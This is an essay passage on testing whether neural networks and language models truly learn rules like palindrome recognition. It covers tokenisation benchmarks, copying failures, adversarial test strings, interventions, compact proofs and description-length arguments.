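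*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with between 2 billion and 32 billion weights on tasks that depend on individual characters. Without writing out any steps, the models counted the letters correctly in 97.7% of one-token English words, but in only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Gemma4-31B, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and is split into the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared". The models counted more accurately on random strings, whose tokens average 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English words.

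Larni and colleagues conclude that tokens, not unfamiliar strings, cause most of the difference. But length could explain part of both results, because words with more tokens tend to be longer, and random strings tend to be shorter than English words with the same number of tokens. The models also counted the letters in one-token words almost perfectly, even though those letters are completely hidden, presumably because the models had learned facts about common words. *CharBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between tokenisation and counting errors. It also found that models had more trouble locating a letter than counting letters, which matters for palindromes because they depend on position.

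### Palindromes and copying in 2026

Larni and colleagues also asked the models whether strings were palindromes. Some models can either answer at once or write out reasoning first, in a thinking mode. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

| Worked examples | Immediate answer | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
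| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

With four examples, nearly all the model's errors were palindromes it rejected. In thinking mode, it accepted 77% of the palindromes and rejected every non-palindrome. When it answered immediately, it accepted 91% of the palindromes and 0.25% of the non-palindromes. Gemma4-31B, given English words and no examples, accepted 68.5% of the palindromes and rejected every non-palindrome.

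A model that has the right rule but sometimes misreads letters should produce this pattern. One misread letter is enough to make a palindrome look like a non-palindrome, but an ordinary non-palindrome usually has several mismatches, and a misreading is unlikely to hide them all. If a model misjudged 6% of matching pairs, it would accept about 78% of palindromes with four pairs, since 0.94⁴ is about 0.78. However, a bias towards answering "no" could also produce these figures.

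The non-palindromes also seem to have been easy to reject. If they came from the benchmark's general list of English words and its random strings, comparing the first and last letters would rule out most of them, including about 25 out of 26 random strings. Near misses, such as strings with only one mismatched pair, would better test whether a model compares every pair of letters.

In tests by Larni and colleagues, models with at least 27 billion weights are now good at several character-level tasks, scoring 90% or more in 25 of 32 results for counting, finding a letter, recognising palindromes and choosing the longest string. The best average score on *CharBench* in 2025 was 70.7%, from GPT-4o, although the two benchmarks use different questions. One task remained very hard for the models Larni and colleagues tested. Given a text of several hundred words and two character positions, the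 best model returned exactly the right stretch of text 6.75% of the time. They did not test the largest models or any whose weights are private, so these results do not show how the strongest current models do on palindromes.

Some stronger models have had trouble copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings made of two symbols. All three failed on a substantial share of them. In one test, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

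Wen and colleagues suspect that the models look for an earlier stretch that resembles what they have just written and copy whatever followed it, rather than finding the next symbol by its position. In a repetitive string, many stretches look alike. This problem differs from that of hidden letters, because the strings contained only two kinds of token. It would probably affect reversal and palindromes too, since those tasks also require finding a particular position among many similar ones.

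The researchers largely removed the problem in small networks by numbering positions by row and column, like cells in a table. The network can then copy each symbol from the position directly above. One-layer transformers trained to copy with this scheme did so perfectly on sequences up to 1,000 times as long as those in training. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests, and those models may not make the same errors.

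### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network that handles only coordinates cannot define gravity in words, so Vafa and colleagues used further training instead of questions in their study of planetary orbits. They reasoned that a network that already works with masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to learn a simple function of them.

A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new orbits. But the forces it gave after further training did not follow Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Researchers used a search program to find the formula that best fitted the transformer's answers. The program found cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one sample of solar systems and sin(r +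 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple comparison method, the search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers in all five samples.

The orbits reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on each other, and the sun barely moves, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path. This could explain the network's failure, but the network also did badly when Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move, and it again failed to recover the law.

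Networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello showed a similar gap. They nearly always predicted legal moves. After further training to output the board, they often produced incorrect boards that had the same legal moves as the correct ones. They had apparently kept enough information to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest, much as the 1986 palindrome network cannot indicate which pair of symbols fails to match.

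Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure on orbits to the input format. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which points were close together, and did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on the square of the distance. An input format that hides distances or letters can make a network appear to lack a rule when it actually lacks the information needed to apply the rule.

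Fixing the format was not enough to produce Newton's law, though. The network that Liu and colleagues restricted to recent positions represented forces, but it made worse long-range predictions than the network that fitted ellipses. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports a similar separation between performance and the quality of the internal model in systems that learn to control simulated pendulums and carts from images. Some controlled them well despite poor internal forecasts, because other parts of the system compensated.

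Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and most of the results were poor. This could be another case of knowing a principle without applying it, since the models could surely have stated Newton's law, but they may instead have failed to recognise what the numbers were.

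### Written-out steps and programs

Writing out steps lets a transformer compute functions that it cannot compute in a single pass. It can also help when tokenization hides the letters in a word. A model can spell "racecar" as separate letters, then compare the first and last letters and work inwards. This is the palindrome version of Levesque's Book B, with the model's written output used as scratch paper. The model's own weights produce every step, so there is a good case for crediting it with the procedure.

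The steps help only if the model carries them out correctly. If it misspells the word at the start, it will compare the wrong letters. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes in thinking mode once the prompt contained examples. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors in the input lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points in thinking mode and 9 in standard mode. Each task had only 100 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but written reasoning evidently doesn't always correct for errors in the input.

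Running code is a harder case because the Python interpreter does the reversing and comparing. One view is that reliable use of a tool counts as understanding. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about belief in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argued that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, just as someone with a good memory would. By analogy, a model that always has an interpreter and uses it whenever a question calls for it could understand palindromes as part of a larger system. That system would handle long strings and new symbols better than most of the trained networks in earlier experiments.

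The opposing view is that the competence lies outside the model. Block's character Jones plays brilliant chess by copying grandmasters' moves, and his method is perfectly reliable, but the skill belongs to the grandmasters. A model that sends every string to a ready-made palindrome checker is like Jones, because it has to use the checker at the right times but doesn't have to understand what the checker does.

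This objection is weaker when the model writes the checker. The interpreter would also run an incorrect program, so the model has to supply the rule. A defender of the second view can reply that the one-line check appears in many programming tutorials, and the model may have memorised it without understanding it. That reply is less convincing if the model can also write correct programs for unusual variations, such as finding strings that are exactly one change away from a palindrome.

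The two views conflict most sharply over a model that writes a correct checker but misjudges short words when it can't run the code. On an ability-based account, the model and the interpreter together may understand palindromes even if the model alone does not. Someone who requires the network itself to do the comparing would deny that the combination is enough. But if the model fails because tokens hide the letters, the program gives it access to the letters, and it already had the rule. Similarly, a blind person can know what a palindrome is and still need someone to read out a printed word. The model still has to get the string into the program, and if it copies a long, repetitive string, it may fail for the reasons that Wen and colleagues describe.

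## Tests that would tell understanding from mere fit

A language model that writes a correct palindrome checker but misjudges whether short words are palindromes passes one test of understanding and fails another. Any single test is limited evidence, because a model could pass it without using the palindrome rule. Several tests together are more informative if each rules out an explanation that the others leave open.

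| Test | What a pass rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New strings of the training length | A table of the training strings | Checking only a few pairs |
| Near misses | Checking only a few pairs | Parity (at even lengths) or position totals |
| Strings such as 10010110 | Parity and position totals | A method tied to the training length |
| Longer strings | Tables, and methods tied to one length | A rule that changes at some greater length |
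| Unseen symbols | A separate rule for each symbol | A comparison that the designer built in |
| Other questions about the string | A bare yes-or-no classifier | A separate method for each question |
| Few training examples | Memorising case by case | Help from the design or earlier training |
| Interventions | An explanation that fits only the outputs | A different mechanism on inputs nobody tried |

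Strings such as 10010110 reveal whether a network relies on particular shortcuts. All four mirror pairs mismatch, but the string has an even number of 1s, and the positions of the 1s within each half add up to 5 (1 + 4 and 2 + 3). A network that relies on parity or these totals will wrongly accept it.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

A random binary string of even length n is a palindrome with probability 2^(−n/2). A device that always answers "no" is therefore right with probability 1 − 2^(−n/2), which is 87.5% at length 6, 96.9% at length 10 and 99.9% at length 20.

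Making half of the test strings palindromes brings that shortcut down to 50%, but other shortcuts still do well. Suppose a network checks only four of the ten pairs in a 20-bit string. It accepts every palindrome and rejects about 94% of random non-palindromes, for a total of 97%. If near misses replace the random non-palindromes, the network detects the changed symbol only when it is in one of the four pairs, so it rejects 40% of the near misses and its total falls to 70%. Separate scores for palindromes and near misses, here 100% and 40%, would also show that all the errors are on near misses.

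A network can also pass every test in a sample and still make errors on other strings. If it is wrong on a share p of strings, it passes N random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1% and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So 3,000 straight passes show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after N straight passes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/N.

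This limit applies only to the kind of strings in the sample. The device that always answers "no" has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 tests on random 40-bit strings, because the sample probably contains no palindromes. Its error rate on random strings is below 0.1%, but it is wrong about every palindrome. The program that compares position totals has about a 20% chance of passing 3,000 tests on random 300-bit strings, and it would pass any number of tests on near misses.

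### Short and long, random and adversarial

Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on 1,800 regular languages in *MLRegTest* to measure how much the choice of test strings matters. These languages do not include palindromes, which are not a regular language. The training strings had 20 to 29 symbols.

Each language had four test sets. The strings were either short (20 to 29 symbols) or long (31 to 50), and either random or adversarial. The adversarial strings came in pairs that differed by a single insertion, deletion or replacement, with one string in the language and one outside it. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

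| | Random strings | Adversarial strings |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 94.4 | 78.1 |
| Long | 88.8 | 73.4 |

Adversarial strings lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and longer strings lowered it by about five. Anyone who tested these networks only on short random strings would have thought they had nearly learned the languages. The averages combine easy and hard languages, and some networks had only 1,000 training examples, so the averages don't predict how well a particular network will do. Length lowered accuracy more than adversarial strings did in two of the 16 classes of language, one of which involves counting in cycles, as parity does.

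Gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of LSTMs, scored about 85% on both short and long adversarial strings, while transformers fell from 76% on short strings to 69% on long ones.

This method needs care with palindromes. A network can sometimes recognize non-palindromes by their length if they were made by insertion or deletion, or by the parity of their symbol counts if they were made by a single replacement. Replacing two symbols in different pairs restores the parity. If half of the non-palindromes have one replacement and half have two, a network that relies on parity will wrongly accept the half with two.

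### Other questions, few examples and interventions

A yes-or-no answer gives little information about a network's method. For an even-length string, a tester could also ask for k, the number of pairs of symbols in mirrored positions that differ. The string is a palindrome exactly when k is 0. In a string of 0s and 1s, changing any one symbol changes k by one, so the 2^k nearest palindromes are each k changes away. For example, 101100 has one mismatched pair, and its nearest palindromes are 101101 and 001100.

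A tester can use these facts to check a network's answers against each other. If the network counts one mismatch in a string but labels the string a palindrome, those two answers contradict each other.

A network is unlikely to name a nearest palindrome by luck. A typical 20-bit string has five mismatched pairs and so 32 nearest palindromes among 1,048,576 possible answers, which gives a blind guess a 1 in 32,768 chance. But a network could always succeed without comparing the string's two halves. It could copy the first half and add its reverse, which changes exactly one symbol in each mismatched pair. Counting mismatches is a better test of whether a network compares the halves, because this method doesn't give the count.

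A network trained on each question separately may still use a separate method for each. A stricter test would train the network on yes-or-no questions and then give it only a few examples of counting mismatches. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test of whether a network that predicted orbits could quickly learn to predict forces.

Limiting the original training examples is useful too. Suppose a network trains on 200 of the 1,024 palindromes of 20 bits, along with 200 near misses. A table of the training strings would recognise only about a fifth of the palindromes. A network that accepts nearly all the other 824, and rejects new near misses, must have found some regularity. This test means little for a language model that has already read about palindromes.

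Interventions test the mechanism more directly. Suppose an analyst thinks that a certain internal value records whether the outer pair of symbols matches. The analyst could copy this value from a run on 101100, where the outer pair doesn't match, into a run on the palindrome 011110. If the analyst is right, the network should now answer "no", while copying the value from a run on 110011, where the outer pair matches, should change nothing. Changing an input symbol would be much less informative, because a lookup table would respond correctly to that too.

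Finding information inside a network is easier than showing that the network uses it. Pavlick's *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks* describes networks that learned made-up names for drawings with different shapes, layouts and strokes. Pavlick could remove the information about layout without destroying the information about shape and stroke, so the networks kept them fairly separate. The evidence that the networks used the separate pieces of information to choose a name was less clear.

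Researchers often interpret a large language model by training a simpler stand-in network to imitate part of it, then studying the stand-in. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the stand-in's 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. In the worst layer of each model, the overlap was between 0.27 and 0.70, where 1 means identical lists.

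Some of this instability came from the models, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the replacements. Even so, an explanation that holds on ordinary inputs may fail on slightly different ones. For palindromes, an analyst should repeat the interventions on longer strings and on strings that are almost palindromes.

### Proofs shorter than checking every case

Running a network on every possible input would remove the uncertainty of sampling, but it usually takes too long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that a network reaches a certain accuracy, measuring a proof's length by how much calculation it needs. A short proof has to use some regularity in the weights, so it is evidence that the network is more than a list of unrelated answers.

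"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copied the number that received the most attention. The paper compares three kinds of proof about how accurate the networks are.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
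|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the simple account of attention | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on an input if it is right on every simpler input that combines the original's largest number, its last number and at most one other of its numbers. This reduced the calculation by a factor of about four million.

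The shortest proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, which is almost true. Each such approximation adds a small error, and the proof must allow for the worst possible combination of these errors. Some proofs of this kind guaranteed almost no accuracy for networks that were nearly perfect. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher when the network's attention was closer to the simple description.

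A very short proof shows that the 1986 palindrome network classifies every string correctly. Three cancellations and two comparisons between its weights show that every palindrome gives a sum of 0 and every other string gives a sum at least 3.4 away from 0. The rest of the proof checks that the remaining weights turn 0 into "yes" and the other sums into "no".

In a proof for a 20-bit network of the same kind, checking ten cancellations and nine comparisons replaces most of the work of running all 1,048,576 strings. A proof for the network with one hidden unit per palindrome has to cover all 1,024 units, because any of them could be wrong.

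*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade researchers' explanations of a network, so the proofs directly measure how well the researchers understand the network. But researchers can find a short proof only if the network has some regularity to exploit. If they fail to find one, they may have missed a regularity that is there.

Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct them from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the original network's internal values at many layers with a single set of features. On a small language model that writes stories, the method gave meaningful guarantees for individual layers but not for the whole model.

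The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies a related standard in *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small networks. The goal is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without a strict proof. ARC measures the "surprise" in an explanation as the number of bits needed to state facts about the weights that could have been otherwise. An explanation is complete if its surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

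The surprise was about 40 bits for a network with ten weights that finds the smaller of two numbers, and ARC thought this was plausibly low enough. ARC also more or less understood a network with 32 weights. It did not fully understand a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but it worked out what several of the hidden units do.

Reading the weights could also reveal errors that are too rare to find by sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the probabilities of rare outputs without running the network. With about as much computation as running the network N times, its estimates were sometimes within 30% of the correct value for probabilities as low as 1/(100N), or one in 300,000 when N is 3,000. So far, the method works only for untrained networks with random weights.

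### Description length as a test

A network that has the palindrome rule should also have a short description. The Python check `string == string[::-1]` has 22 characters, or 176 bits at eight bits per character, while the list of 20-bit palindromes takes 20,480 bits. If someone can compress a network to about the size of the rule without changing its answers, it can't be storing the list.

Predictors with short descriptions are also less likely to fit the data by luck. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors have descriptions of k bits or fewer. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a badly wrong predictor is unlikely to agree with many independent examples, and that when there are few candidates, it is unlikely that any of the bad ones will.

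Suppose a rule is wrong on at least a share ε of strings. It fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no more than e^(−εN). The chance that any such rule of k bits or fewer fits them all is therefore at most

2^k e^(−εN).

For ε = 1%, a 176-bit rule needs about 12,500 examples to bring this chance below 5%. A 20,480-bit list needs 1.4 million, more than the number of 20-bit strings. The networks in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* had about 64,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, each would need about 142 million examples, so the argument gives no useful guarantee for these networks unless someone compresses them first. Even then, it covers only strings of the same kind as the examples.

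Training can aim for short descriptions directly. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with a correct recurrent network for each of six formal languages. They then modified these networks by evolutionary search, with either a penalty on description length or a standard penalty on the weights. The table gives the size of the resulting networks and how far their test loss exceeded the best possible value.

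| Language | Description length penalty | Squared weights penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Strings such as aaabbb | 139 bits, 0.1% | 600 bits, 11.4% |
| Two kinds of nested brackets | 327 bits, 2.0% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% |
| Fragment of English | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |

The brackets are the closest of these to palindromes, since both require a stack or something like it. Abudy and colleagues explain that small weights don't guarantee simplicity, because one weight with enough digits could store an entire training set. The searches started from correct networks, so these results are better evidence that the description length penalty keeps good solutions than that it finds them.

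*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that keeping weights small can also achieve the best possible compression. The proof holds only in the limit of infinitely complex tasks and with a carefully adjusted penalty, so it does not contradict the poor results on these small tasks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that training objectives with a similar guarantee exist for transformers, but finds that these objectives may be hard to optimise.

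In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate the description length of a network's trained weights from its training. They train the network on one batch of examples, measure how many bits of information the next batch's labels give it, add that batch to the training set and repeat. They then subtract the number of bits that the same labels would give the finished network. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average result is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights.

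If palindromes and near misses were equally common, a lookup table would need one bit to encode the label of each new string, however many strings it had already stored. A network that found the rule would need almost no more bits from then on. In tests on two standard sets of photographs, this measure correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether simplicity explains why very large networks generalise.

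*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proves that the proportion of programs with a much shorter underlying algorithm approaches zero as programs get larger. So if a trained network has one, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Failing to find one proves little, because no general method can find the shortest description of every program. The network that multiplied modulo 113, for example, looked messy until someone reordered the numbers.

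### Rules that no finite set of tests excludes

A network could pass every test and still follow a rule like "quindrome", which differs from "palindrome" only for strings longer than any tested. Kripke's problem means there are always such rules, but a particular kind of network may be unable to follow most of them.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on every string. This is because such a transformer can pass through only a limited number of internal states as it reads a string, and can never return to one it has left. The length depends on the size and precision of the transformers and the number of symbols.

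Henry and colleagues also found that a few long training strings can be more useful than many short ones. When C is 20 and the strings are binary, by their formula a guarantee requires about 590,000 times as many examples with strings of up to 20 bits as with strings of up to 40 bits.

This doesn't help with palindromes, because no transformer of this kind recognises them at every length. More precise transformers can compute more functions, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for them in general, even when they have only two layers.

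The proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. A two-layer transformer can be built to accept a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve a given equation. It gives the same answers as a transformer that always answers "no" until the strings are long enough to contain a solution, and no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. There are only finitely many transformers of a given size, so strings up to some length are enough to tell them all apart, but there is no general way to find that length.

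So the objection is correct if the aim is certainty, but testing can still make a deviant rule very unlikely. In Python, the quindrome rule takes 72 characters and the palindrome rule takes 22, because the quindrome rule has to include the cutoff and what happens after it. An analyst might also find the part of a quindrome network that detects the cutoff. We accept this kind of evidence about people, whose records are also finite.

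### Tests that people would fail

Most people would fail some of these tests, such as judging strings of 1,000 symbols without paper, yet they understand palindromes.

Pavlick argues that success on behavioural tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a rule. A system with the right rule may still fail because it misreads the input or because strong expectations override what it reads. Pavlick compares such a system with one that learns each case separately. Both may do worse on rare items, so poor performance on those items doesn't distinguish them. But misreadings should explain the wrong answers only in the system with a rule.

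A tester could ask a language model to copy each string before judging whether it is a palindrome. If the model copies the palindrome 101101 as 101100 and answers "no", it has judged the copied string correctly. If it copies the string perfectly and still answers "no", misreading is a less likely explanation.

A gradual fall in accuracy as strings get longer suggests that small mistakes are accumulating. For example, someone who judges each matching pair correctly 99% of the time will accept about 90% of 20-symbol palindromes and 37% of 200-symbol ones. A sudden drop just beyond the training length suggests instead that the method itself no longer works.

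When a test compares a language model with people, both should get similar help. If people can use paper, the model should be allowed to write out its steps. Tests with few examples or new symbols should also account for the experience people bring to them.

Compact proofs and short descriptions are even less suitable as minimum requirements for understanding. Nobody can write a compact proof of a person's accuracy at recognising palindromes, or measure the length of the rule in their brain. If a network meets these standards, we have unusually good evidence about its method, but a network that doesn't may still understand palindromes as well as most people do.
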